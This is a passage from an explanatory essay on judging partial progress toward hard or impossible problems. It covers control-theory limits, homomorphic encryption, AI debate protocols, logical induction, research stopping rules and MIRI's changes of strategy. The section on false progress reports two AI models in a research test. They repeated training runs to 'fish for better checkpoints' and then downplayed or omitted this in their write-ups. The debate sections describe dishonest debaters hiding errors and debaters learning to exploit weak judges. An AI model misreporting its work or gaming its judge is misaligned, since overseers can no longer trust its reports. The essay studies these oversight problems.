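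The integral also assumes that the control input has no size limit. If $\dot x = px + u$ and the command $u$ cannot exceed $U$ in size, no controller can bring $x$ back to zero once it exceeds $U/p$. Sweden's Gripen fighter was about half as unstable as the X-29, but a prototype crashed in 1989 when its control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow the commands. Engineers redesigned the control laws, but another Gripen crashed for similar reasons in 1993. Stein estimates that the Chernobyl reactor's unstable pole in 1986 was only 1.5 to 2 radians per second, but the control rods were too slow and too weak to stop the rise in power.

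### Stability questions that no algorithm can answer

In 2000, the control theorists Vincent Blondel and John Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of linear rules, whether a system that switches between them stays bounded under every order of switching. They had already shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether any linear feedback rule with each gain in a given range can stabilize a given linear system.

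Engineers work around this with sufficient conditions, tests that only stable systems pass, though some stable systems fail them. Suppose a system has two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Each step replaces either $x$ or $y$ with $x+y$, then multiplies both numbers by 0.6. One simple test is whether the larger number shrinks at every step. This system fails, because if both numbers start at 1, one of them becomes 1.2. But checking all 64 possible sequences of six steps shows that neither number can end above $21 \times 0.6^6 \approx 0.98$ times the original maximum, so the system always settles to zero.

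A better test requires checking only one step. Before the multiplication by 0.6, the distance $\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ grows by a factor of at most 1.618, so the full step always shrinks it by at least 2.9%. A quantity that always decreases like this is called a Lyapunov function. Finding one proves that the system is stable, but failing to find one doesn't show whether it is stable or not.

This example is simple enough to measure how conservative the first test is. The test accepts multipliers below 0.5, while the system is stable up to 0.618. An engineer who used only that test would give up almost a fifth of the usable range, but would never approve an unstable system.

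### Witsenhausen's two controllers

When a system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, a linear rule is optimal for a single controller that retains all its measurements. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed that a linear rule may not be optimal when there are two controllers. In his example, the state starts at a random value with standard deviation $\sigma$. The first controller observes the state exactly and can move it at a cost of $k^2$ times the square of the distance. The second observes the new state with added noise of variance 1 and can move it at no cost. The remaining cost is the square of the final state.

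With $\sigma = 5$ and $k = 0.2$, the best linear rules have a cost of 0.96. In Witsenhausen's alternative, the first controller moves the state to 5 or −5, whichever is nearer. The second controller then only has to tell those two values apart, which is easy despite the noise. This has a cost of 0.404, nearly all of it from the first move. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) explains that the first controller's move also sends a signal to the second.

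Nobody has found a formula for the best rules in this case. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, proved that linear rules are always best if $\sigma$ is at most 1/2. For larger $\sigma$, they proved that linear rules are best exactly when $k$ reaches a threshold, which is about 1.98 at $\sigma = 5$ and approaches 2 as $\sigma$ grows. Below the threshold, the first controller's best rule is so irregular that no formula built from polynomials, exponentials and logarithms describes it exactly.

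An engineer may not need an exact formula. Lu and Li numerically found a rule with a cost of 0.174 in the classic case. They also cite a 2013 result by Grover, Park and Sahai, who gave rules whose cost is within a constant factor of the best possible for all values of $k$ and $\sigma$, which is good enough for many purposes.

### Quantitative limits for AI systems

No published result yet establishes a limit on the safety of AI systems the way Bode's integral does for the robustness of aircraft. Engineers agreed on the equations of flight and could measure an aircraft's unstable pole. AI researchers have no comparable equations for a language model's behavior and no standard unit for how far that behavior departs from what people intended.

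*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that alignment researchers should borrow control theory's models and guarantees. As an illustration, it treats a safety score as a weighted sum of a neural network's parameters plus noise, and proposes LQG control to keep the score on target. This is a toy model, and LQG is a risky choice for it. Doyle showed that an LQG controller can fail because of a tiny error in its model, and a linear model of a neural network will have much larger errors.

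Others apply control theory to AI agents after training. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) treats a language model's errors as bounded disturbances, so that researchers can use Lyapunov's methods to show that the system around it stays stable. The guarantee holds only if the errors stay within the assumed bound. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) defines an agent's control lag as the number of steps between detecting an anomaly and getting a correction to the model. This lag can be measured, and it resembles the delays that limit an aircraft's bandwidth. To turn it into a limit, researchers would also need to know how fast an agent's errors grow if left uncorrected.

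Several recent theorems state limits. Nayebi proves a lower bound on the number of bits that people and AI systems must exchange to agree on objectives. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) treats human feedback as a channel with limited capacity and derives lower and upper bounds on alignment error from that capacity. More data cannot reduce the lower bound. Cao's two bounds apply to the same error only under matching assumptions about the data and the loss. There is also no standard way to measure the capacity of human judgment.

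*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that gives public advice to an attacker and a defender without knowing which is which. In almost all the games it considers, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations. Advice that always lets the defender play perfectly therefore helps the attacker play perfectly too. This is still a yes-or-no result, and Mattsson and colleagues say it is less clear how to measure the tradeoff, for example whether a small loss of helpfulness could prevent all the harm.

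The closest match to a control-theory limit comes from Apple. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ask how much training can raise a model's average reward, a score for the quality of its answers, without changing the model too much. They measure the change by the KL divergence, which is zero if the trained model $\pi$ gives every answer with the same probability as the original model $\pi_0$. If $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of divergence, the largest possible gain in reward is

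$$\lambda\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the best model for that penalty. Suppose a model gives safe answers half the time, and the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best trained model gives safe answers 88% of the time, at a divergence of 0.33. No training method can do better without a larger divergence.

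Researchers can estimate this limit before training, using only the original model's answers and their rewards. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did so for a safety task and a summarization task. Generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest reward came close to the limit, but required almost 10,000 answers per question at the high end. Three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short of the limit.

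The theorem limits reward, but a reward model can be wrong. In the same example, suppose that 1% of the original model's answers are harmful but persuasive, and that the reward model mistakenly gives them a reward of 3. With $\lambda = 1$, optimal training raises the share of safe answers from 50% to 66%. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it lowers that share to 45% and raises the share of harmful but persuasive answers to 49%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the damage depends exponentially on the reward error divided by $\lambda$. Averaging several reward models helps only if they do not make the same mistakes. To calculate how much harm a given amount of training could do, developers would need to compare their reward model with a perfect one, which they do not have.

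## Judging whether partial results are progress

A straightedge and compass can trisect a right angle and every angle made by repeatedly halving it, such as 45°, 22.5° and 11.25°. Greek geometers could have published a newly trisected angle every year for two thousand years without getting closer to a general method, since none exists. Partial results can accumulate indefinitely on an impossible problem, so their number is weak evidence of progress toward a solution.

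Four questions are more useful than a count:

1. Value: would the result still be useful if the full problem turned out to be impossible?
2. Obstacle: does it remove a difficulty that someone had already named?
3. Extension: does the method carry over to harder cases? If not, does the proof explain why it stops?
4. Evidence: would the result have been harder to get if the full problem had no solution?

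By Bayes' theorem, a partial result multiplies the odds that the problem is solvable by the chance of getting that result if a solution exists, divided by the chance of getting it if none does. If those chances are 80% and 40%, the odds double, and a credence of 50% rises to about 67%. Trisecting a 45° angle with compass and straightedge was equally easy whether or not a general method existed, so doing it should not have changed anyone's credence that one did.

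### Computing on encrypted data

Suppose a hospital wants a cloud company to analyze its records without being able to read them. In 1978 Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos suggested that an encryption scheme might let the company compute on the encrypted records and return an encrypted answer. They could not find a secure scheme that did this for every computation. Cryptographers now call such a scheme fully homomorphic. Gentry explains in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* that a scheme only needs to add and multiply encrypted bits without limit, because those two operations can express AND, OR and NOT.

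RSA, the encryption method that Rivest and Adleman had just invented with Adi Shamir, already allows encrypted numbers to be multiplied. In its simplest form it encrypts a number $m$ as $m^e$ modulo $N$, so multiplying the encryptions of two numbers gives the encryption of the numbers' product. With the toy key $N = 33$ and $e = 3$, 2 is encrypted as 8 and 4 as 31. The product $8 \times 31 = 248$ leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, and 17 is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Other schemes, such as one Pascal Paillier published in 1999, allow encrypted numbers to be added but not multiplied.

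In 2005 Dan Boneh, Eu-Jin Goh and Kobbi Nissim found an encryption scheme that allows any number of additions and one multiplication on encrypted data. It multiplies with an elliptic-curve pairing, which takes two elements of one group and produces an element of a different group. The scheme has no pairing for that second group, so it can't multiply the result again.

### Gentry's bootstrapping

Craig Gentry, then a graduate student at Stanford, found the first fully homomorphic encryption scheme in 2009. He and three colleagues later published a simpler version that uses ordinary whole numbers. The secret key is a large odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit, one adds a small random number, called the noise, to a large random multiple of $p$. The noise is odd if the bit is 1 and even if it is 0. To decrypt, one divides by $p$ and checks whether the remainder is odd or even.

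Let $p = 1001$. Then 37,042, which is $37p + 5$, and 52,059, which is $52p + 7$, both encrypt 1. Their sum has remainder 12 when divided by $p$, which is even, so it decrypts to 0, the correct value of 1 + 1 modulo 2. Their product has remainder 35, which is odd, so it correctly decrypts to 1. But squaring that product raises the noise to $35^2 = 1225$, which is larger than $p$. The remainder is then 224, which is even, so decryption gives 0 instead of 1.

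Decrypting the data and encrypting it again would remove the noise, but the cloud company must not have the key. Bootstrapping lets the company do this without seeing the data:

1. The company holds an encrypted bit $c$ with nearly as much noise as the scheme can tolerate. The hospital has published a second public key, and has used it to encrypt the first secret key.
2. The company encrypts every binary digit of $c$ with the second public key, so the bit is now inside two layers of encryption.
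3. Using the scheme's own additions and multiplications, the company runs the decryption procedure on the encrypted digits of $c$ and the encrypted first key. This removes the inner layer while the outer layer stays in place.
4. The output is the original bit, encrypted under the second key. The old noise is gone. The new noise comes only from running the decryption procedure.
5. If there is room for one more addition or multiplication, the company performs it, and then repeats the process with a third key.

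Gentry compares this to a jeweler whose workers assemble rings inside locked boxes with built-in gloves that stiffen after a minute. When the gloves stiffen, a worker can put the box inside a fresh one that contains the first box's key, unlock it there and keep working, as long as unlocking takes less than a minute.

A scheme therefore only has to handle its own decryption procedure and one more operation, not every computation. Gentry, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Using Ideal Lattices*, describes his starting scheme as "almost bootstrappable". In the whole-number version, decryption multiplies $c$ by $1/p$, and multiplying two long numbers creates too much noise. His remedy was to publish a long list of numbers, a few of which add up to roughly $1/p$, and keep secret which ones. Whoever encrypts a bit multiplies $c$ by every number on the list in advance, so decryption only has to add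 a few of the products. This requires another hardness assumption, that no efficient attacker can work out which numbers on the list are the secret few.

### Could anyone in 2005 have known?

According to American Scientist's *Alice and Bob in Cipherspace*, people before 2009 saw fully homomorphic encryption as a fantasy. The 2005 scheme, which allowed one multiplication on encrypted data, was useful whether or not they were right. One multiplication is enough, for example, to add up prices times quantities when both are encrypted. The scheme also removed a known obstacle by combining addition and multiplication. It did not extend to a second multiplication, but its construction showed that this would have needed a pairing that nobody had. The scheme was weak evidence that unlimited multiplication was possible, because a single multiplication would probably have been just as easy to achieve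 if unlimited multiplication had been impossible.

Researchers had also shown how to break, in subexponential time, any fully homomorphic scheme that always encrypts a given message in the same way. This result does not apply to schemes that encrypt with fresh randomness, as Gentry's does, though it could have looked like the beginning of an impossibility proof.

Also in 2005, Oded Regev introduced learning with errors, which became the basis of much faster fully homomorphic schemes from 2011 onward. Hardly anyone at the time would have listed it as a partial result about computing on encrypted data. So the answer is almost certainly no, because an observer in 2005 had one result that led to no further progress and another whose relevance could not yet be seen.

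The bootstrapping theorem changed this by specifying how much partial progress was enough. Until then, a scheme that could do a hundred multiplications in a row was still infinitely far from one with no limit. Afterwards, cryptographers could compare what a scheme could handle with what its decryption required. With 100-bit noise and a 10,000-bit key, the whole-number scheme can multiply fewer than 100 fresh encrypted bits together, while its original decryption procedure needs to multiply roughly 10,000. Anyone who knew the theorem could measure this gap and see that simplifying decryption would close it.

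### AI debate from 2018 to 2023

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by having them debate. Two systems defend opposite answers to a question too hard for the human judge, and each tries to expose flaws in the other's argument until they disagree about something the judge can check. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from some position in a board game. The judge cannot examine every possible game, but the debaters can play one, and the judge can see who won. If both play perfectly, the debater with the right answer wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate lets a judge with polynomial time settle any question that a computer could settle with a polynomial amount of memory. They assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes.

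*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that when people debated physics questions under such rules, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. Its simplified example is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, has any prime factors. A dishonest debater picks a number $X$ and argues that no prime factor is below $X$ and none is above it, so there are none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, because fast tests show that the number is composite, but working out which one would be a step towards factoring it.

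Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem. If one step in a million is wrong, checking a thousand random steps has a 0.1% chance of finding the error. An honest argument can be just as long and fragile, so a judge who rejects all long arguments will lose some true conclusions. Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope behind the original theorem had been "overly optimistic", and that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors or robust enough to survive a few.

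*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. One debater writes out a computation in full, the other points to a wrong step, and the judge consults human judgment only a fixed number of times, however long the computation is. The honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. But the method requires a complete argument that a person could have checked step by step, and the debater has to write all of it out, so it avoids obfuscation by giving up the shortcuts that made debate attractive.

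### Prover-estimator debate and the work of 2026

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reintroduced the shortcuts. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and argue that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. In the factoring example, Bob could give both of Alice's claims a probability of 50%. Alice does not know which claim is false either, so she cannot show that he is wrong about a particular one, and she loses.

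An honest prover can fail if its argument is fragile. If Bob gives each of 1,000 necessary steps a 99% probability and treats them as independent, the whole argument gets a probability of 0.004%, even if every step is correct. The protocol therefore accepts a true claim only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) announcement, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the obfuscation problem. A majority vote over independent pieces of evidence can make an argument stable, but *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction* points out that the judge cannot verify that the pieces are independent.

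In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of the relevant published papers support it, and Alice says that two-thirds do. If at most half do, she lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from the papers she counted as supporting the claim, and catches a lie with probability at least $\frac{1/6}{2/3} = 1/4$. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single lie could decide the outcome, and Bob wins by showing that her argument is too sensitive.

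Each paper's correctness may need a debate of its own. Over five such levels, Bob's chance of following a lie all the way down is at least $1/4^5$, or 1 in 1,024. A few thousand repetitions will almost certainly expose Alice, whereas checking everything with 99 subclaims at each level would take about 9.5 billion checks. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, using only its answers to questions. This result answers the question about extension well because it identifies the assumption researchers have to drop to get further.

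Other work from 2026 examined different assumptions:

- Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that a judge needs to read only 33 bits to settle a computation with about a billion logic gates. They again assumed all-powerful debaters.
- Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, objected that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They replaced the pair with a single prover, but for computations that rely on human judgment as a black box, their method works only if a few wrong answers would not change the result. They cite a proof that no single-prover method works for all such computations.
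- Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, pointed out that earlier theorems had said almost nothing about how the debaters learn to win. They found cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers but cooperating ones do after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found cases in which each error by the judge can cause many errors by the debaters.
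- *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) questioned whether honesty is a sufficient goal, because an honest debater can still disclose information that it should have withheld.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested debate on code and logic tasks. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique, with no rebuttals, gave most of the benefit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites earlier work in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

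Debate does well on three of the four questions. An easily produced critique is useful even if debate can never supervise a superintelligence, researchers named the obstacles before removing some of them, and Li and colleagues proved where their approach stops working. Debate does poorly on evidence. The theorems would still be true, and probably just as easy to prove, if human judges made systematic mistakes or the important arguments were all fragile. Experiments on those two problems would be better evidence of whether debate will work on powerful AI than another theorem that assumes neither problem exists.

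### Self-trusting agents and logical induction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. In this problem, an AI takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms $T$, that the action is safe. Before it can build a smarter successor that follows the same rule, it has to prove in general that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe, because it cannot predict what the successor will do. If the successor also uses $T$, then $T$ has to prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true" for every statement $S$ that an action is safe.

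Löb's theorem, from 1955, shows that $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $S$, then $S$ is true" only for statements $S$ that it already proves. Suppose $T$ proves this for some $S$, and add "$S$ is false" to the axioms. The enlarged system can prove that $T$ does not prove $S$. This amounts to proving that the enlarged system is consistent, because adding "$S$ is false" creates a contradiction only if $T$ proves $S$. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. So the enlarged system is inconsistent, which means $T$ proves $S$.

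An AI that trusted its own axioms completely could prove that every action is safe. It could consistently trust a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI made progress by using probabilities instead of proofs. Standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1, so it doesn't allow Aaronson's 96% credence that P differs from NP. Their alternative, logical induction, treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and traders are efficient programs that buy and sell shares every day. Garrabrant's group proved that an algorithm can set the prices so that no such trader makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Each day the algorithm combines a growing list of traders, limits each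 one's budget, and finds prices at which the combination gains almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

The resulting beliefs are sensible because a trader could exploit foolish ones. For example, if no efficient program can find a pattern in the distant digits of pi, the price of "this digit is 7" approaches 10 cents. The algorithm also learns to trust itself, in roughly the sense that it gives a statement a high probability now, conditional on giving it a high probability later. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because such trust falls short of certainty.

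Logical induction did not solve the original problem. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. It also produces beliefs rather than decisions. An AI choosing whether to build a successor has to consider what would happen if it chose differently, and logical induction provides no way to do this.

MIRI has since changed course, but the theorem is still valuable. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking asked how people should assign probabilities to mathematical statements they have not yet worked out, and logical induction is one of the best answers so far. The algorithm is little evidence that people can build a safe self-modifying AI, because it would exist whether or not they can.

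### False progress

A badly stated goal can have a worthless solution. Gentry gives an example from computing on encrypted data, in which the cloud company sends back the encrypted data with a note describing the computation, and the customer decrypts the data and does the computation. This scheme handles every computation, so Gentry rules it out by requiring that decrypting an answer take no more work than decrypting a fresh message. Before counting a partial result as progress, it is worth checking whether a trivial solution would also have met the goal.

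Measurable substitutes are harder to spot. Experiments on debate need a judge who knows less than the debaters, and researchers can easily arrange this by hiding a text from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that earlier studies often found no benefit when nothing was hidden. Debaters can quote the hidden text to the judge but have no equivalent way to pass on their skill, so success with hidden texts may not carry over to judges who are simply less capable. Similarly, researchers need tasks with answers that a program can check so that they can tell whether the judge was right, but these are the tasks for which people need debate least.

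Researchers and AI systems can also overstate their findings. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a new training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable's method did not improve performance.

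The models' write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score more likely by chance. If scores vary randomly around an average, the best of 20 runs will typically be almost two standard deviations above it, even for a method that does nothing. Transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their results. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described the mechanisms in detail without making clear that these mechanisms had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

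Owen and Bye could catch this because the task had a numerical score and they read the transcripts. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that agents have been making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but that in much of AI research it is not. Many alignment questions have neither a score nor an automatic proof checker like Lean. If an AI reports that it has made another model more honest, someone has to decide what honesty means, design tests that the model will not recognize, and find out how many versions the AI tried before reporting one.

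Even where alignment research consists of theorems, a proof checker can verify only part of what matters. An early version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as coauthors found and fixed it. A proof checker such as Lean could have caught that error, but it could not have checked whether the arguments that people will need to judge are stable.

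## Deciding when to stop, switch or return

Partial results can lead researchers to continue a project long after its chance of success has become too small to justify the work. To decide whether to continue, a researcher has to compare what another year of work is likely to achieve with the time and money it will take. In the simplest case, she can calculate before starting the project when it would be best to stop.

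### A stopping rule for one approach

Suppose she has only one approach. If the problem is solvable, success arrives at a constant rate $\lambda$ per year. If it is unsolvable, success never arrives. A solution is worth $V$, and work costs $c$ per year. If her credence that the problem is solvable is $p$, working for a short time $dt$ brings an expected gain of $p\lambda V\,dt$ and costs $c\,dt$. She should therefore continue as long as

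$$p\lambda V > c.$$

She needs to consider only the next month. Effort can sometimes be worthwhile for what it may teach, but short of a solution, all she can learn here is that she has failed again, which lowers $p$. If the next month is not worth the effort, later months will be worth even less.

By the update formula, $t$ years of failure multiply the odds that the problem is solvable by $e^{-\lambda t}$. Let the starting credence be 0.5, with $\lambda = 0.2$, $V = 100$ and $c = 3$. Work is worth its cost while $p$ is above $3/20 = 0.15$. Her credence falls to about 0.27 after five years and reaches 0.15 after about 8.7, when she should stop. In general, for a starting credence $p_0$, the stopping time is

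$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\cdot\frac{\lambda V - c}{c}\right).$$

The logarithm makes $T$ fairly insensitive to the value of a solution. Doubling $V$ to 200 extends the work from 8.7 years to only 12.6. If $\lambda$ doubles instead, she should stop sooner, after 6.3 years, because each year of failure is stronger evidence against a solution. At $\lambda = 0.05$ she should not start, since she would need a credence above 0.6.

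Someone who follows this rule will often fail. In the original example, she finds a solution 41% of the time, for an expected gain of 41 and an expected cost of 19. When she stops, there is still a 15% chance that more work would eventually have solved the problem. The years she has already spent affect the decision only as evidence.

Economists call such choices bandit problems, after slot machines. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, studied players who choose between a safe machine and a risky one that may or may not be any good. A good risky machine pays out at random times, again and again, so the first payout also reveals that it is worth playing in future. This makes it worth trying for longer. If the safe machine pays $s$ per year, a good risky one pays $g$ on average, and the discount rate is $r$, a single player should give up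 when her credence falls to

$$\frac{rs}{rg + \lambda(g-s)}.$$

With $s = 3$, $g = 20$, $\lambda = 0.2$ and $r = 0.05$, this is 0.034 instead of 0.15, and she should keep trying for almost 17 years. It is therefore worth trying a method for longer if it would solve a series of problems rather than only one.

Keller and colleagues found that players who can see one another's results experiment too little, because each would rather leave the experimenting to others. *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (2010) describes an opposite effect, in which a player may continue past the point where she would stop if she were alone, because her results may bring others back to the risky option and she would benefit from their work.

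### A bad idea or a hard problem

Most researchers can think of more than one approach to a problem. If the first one fails, the approach may have been bad, or the problem may be harder than they thought. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, Wu (2026) works out what to do when a solver cannot tell which.

In the model, each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others, and a flawed approach never succeeds. The problem is either easy or hard, and valid approaches succeed faster on an easy problem. Coming up with a new approach reduces the solver's payoff by a fixed amount. She then divides her effort among the approaches she has. Effort doesn't reduce her payoff, but she prefers to succeed sooner. She observes only whether she has succeeded.

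If a researcher knows how hard the problem is, she should work on each approach for a fixed time, then drop it for good if it hasn't worked. Because she already knows the difficulty, failure with one approach is no evidence about any other, so a new approach always looks as good as the previous one did when it was new. Once she prefers a new approach to the old one, nothing later changes that.

If a solver does not know how hard the problem is, failure with one approach should change what she expects from all the others. In one of Wu's examples, an approach has a 75% chance of being valid, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A valid approach succeeds at rate 2 if the problem is easy and 1 if it is hard. A solution is worth 1, a new approach costs 0.1, and the discount rate is 1. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06, then on a second until time 2.12. The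 table shows what she should believe if both fail.

| Time | Credence that the problem is easy | Credence that approach 1 is valid | Expected success rate of approach 1 | Expected success rate of a new approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 1.06 | 40% | 41% | 0.518 | 1.050 |
| 2.12 | 31% | 43% | 0.516 | 0.981 |

Between the last two rows she does no work on approach 1, yet she becomes slightly more confident that it is valid. This is because the failure of approach 2 suggests that the problem is hard, and on a hard problem a valid approach could easily have failed for as long as approach 1 did. The expected success rate of approach 1 hardly changes, while that of a new approach falls by about 7%. She therefore returns to approach 1 at time 2.12 and divides her effort between approaches 1 and 2. At time 2.25 she starts a third.

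She then repeats the pattern. She works on the newest approach alone until it has had as much effort as each of the others, works on all of them together for a while, and then starts another. The effort she gives each approach before starting a new one increases every time, up to a limit. With these numbers, it stays between 0.79, the right amount if she knew the problem was easy, and 1.53, the right amount if she knew it was hard.

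The researcher keeps starting new approaches indefinitely, as long as valid approaches have some chance of success on a hard problem. After enough work, the most likely explanation for her failures is that all her approaches were flawed. Flawed approaches fail whether the problem is easy or hard, so her credence that it is easy drifts back towards 50%, where a new approach was worth starting.

The result is different if the hard problem is impossible, with a success rate of zero. Long failure is then evidence of impossibility even if some approaches were flawed. Her credence that the problem is solvable would be 20% after endless work on one approach and about 6% after endless work on two. If starting a new approach reduces her payoff by 0.05, she should try a second but not a third. She keeps working on the two she has only because effort doesn't reduce her payoff in the model. If it did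 so as much as in real research, she would eventually stop.

The difference between a tiny success rate and zero matters less in practice than in the theorem. If valid approaches take thousands of years on average to solve a hard problem, the solver's credence also takes thousands of years to drift back, which is far longer than her career.

### What the models leave out

Under the simple rule, the tenth year of work is as likely to succeed as the first, but real researchers learn as they go. Suppose someone needs five years of training before she has any chance of success. If she followed the rule, she would not start, because the first year's expected gain is zero. But the project in the first example has an expected net value of 22. Ignoring discounting, she would still have 7 left after subtracting 15 for the training.

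Partial results can also offset some of the cost of the work. If they are worth 2 per year, the net cost in the first example falls from 3 to 1, and the researcher should continue for 14.7 years. She should recognize, though, that by the end she is working mainly for the partial results.

In Wu's main model, all new approaches look equally good. But people usually try their best ideas first, so each new idea tends to look worse than the last. Wu notes that it can therefore be worth working longer on old approaches, even when the difficulty is known.

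A deadline has mixed effects. An approach that succeeds at a rate of 0.2 per year has a 63% chance of success in five years but only 18% in one, so it may not be worth paying to start it late. Wu cites a model by Carnehl and Schneider in which time pressure alone can make a solver return to her first approach. Yet Wu finds that when the difficulty is known, a little urgency makes a very patient solver move to new approaches sooner, while a very impatient solver delays the move because she would rather pay for the next approach later.

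The decision also depends on competitors. A competitor may solve the problem first, which lowers the value of continuing, or may publish a failed attempt that others then don't need to repeat. Wu leaves competition between solvers to future work.

### Why new tools reopen old questions

The researcher in the first example stopped when her credence was 0.15. Suppose a new tool then makes success five times faster if the problem is solvable, raising $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 1. The expected gain is now 15 per year and the cost is 3, so she should start again. She should stop for good after about another 1.7 years without success, when her credence falls to 0.03.

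She was still right to stop earlier, because the approach was too slow for its cost until the new tool arrived. The old failures still count, which is why she returns with a credence of 0.15 instead of 0.5, but they are weak evidence about a method nobody could have tried. If she had originally meant "solvable with the methods of the time", the new tool should raise her credence as well as $\lambda$.

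New tools cannot overturn an impossibility proof, but a question that people dropped because of a hardness assumption is open again if the assumption turns out to be false, as the exponential time hypothesis did. OpenAI's October results also cost far less per problem than a year's salary, so anyone who gave up on a mathematical problem before 2026 because it would take too long has reason to reconsider whether it is worth attempting.

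### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI, where researchers developed logical induction, has stopped and switched directions several times. According to MIRI's history, its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From about 2006 it concentrated on building communities of people interested in the risks of such AI, and in 2013 it shifted its focus to the theory of agents.

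In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, most of which it kept private. It wanted to find a basis for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then the executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there.

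Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Wu's model includes the same uncertainty, except for the possibility that the researchers had a valid approach and carried it out badly. Soares also thought it better to give up and try something else if work was going too slowly to affect the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old work and others explored new ideas. MIRI acknowledged that the rescue attempts took time away from the search for better plans.

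After three more years of looking, MIRI announced in January 2024 that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make enough progress in time. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in late 2023, and their median forecast was that human-level general AI would arrive in nine years. Its leaders also saw that policymakers and the public had become more willing to discuss the danger since the release of ChatGPT. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It thought this was very unlikely to work, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

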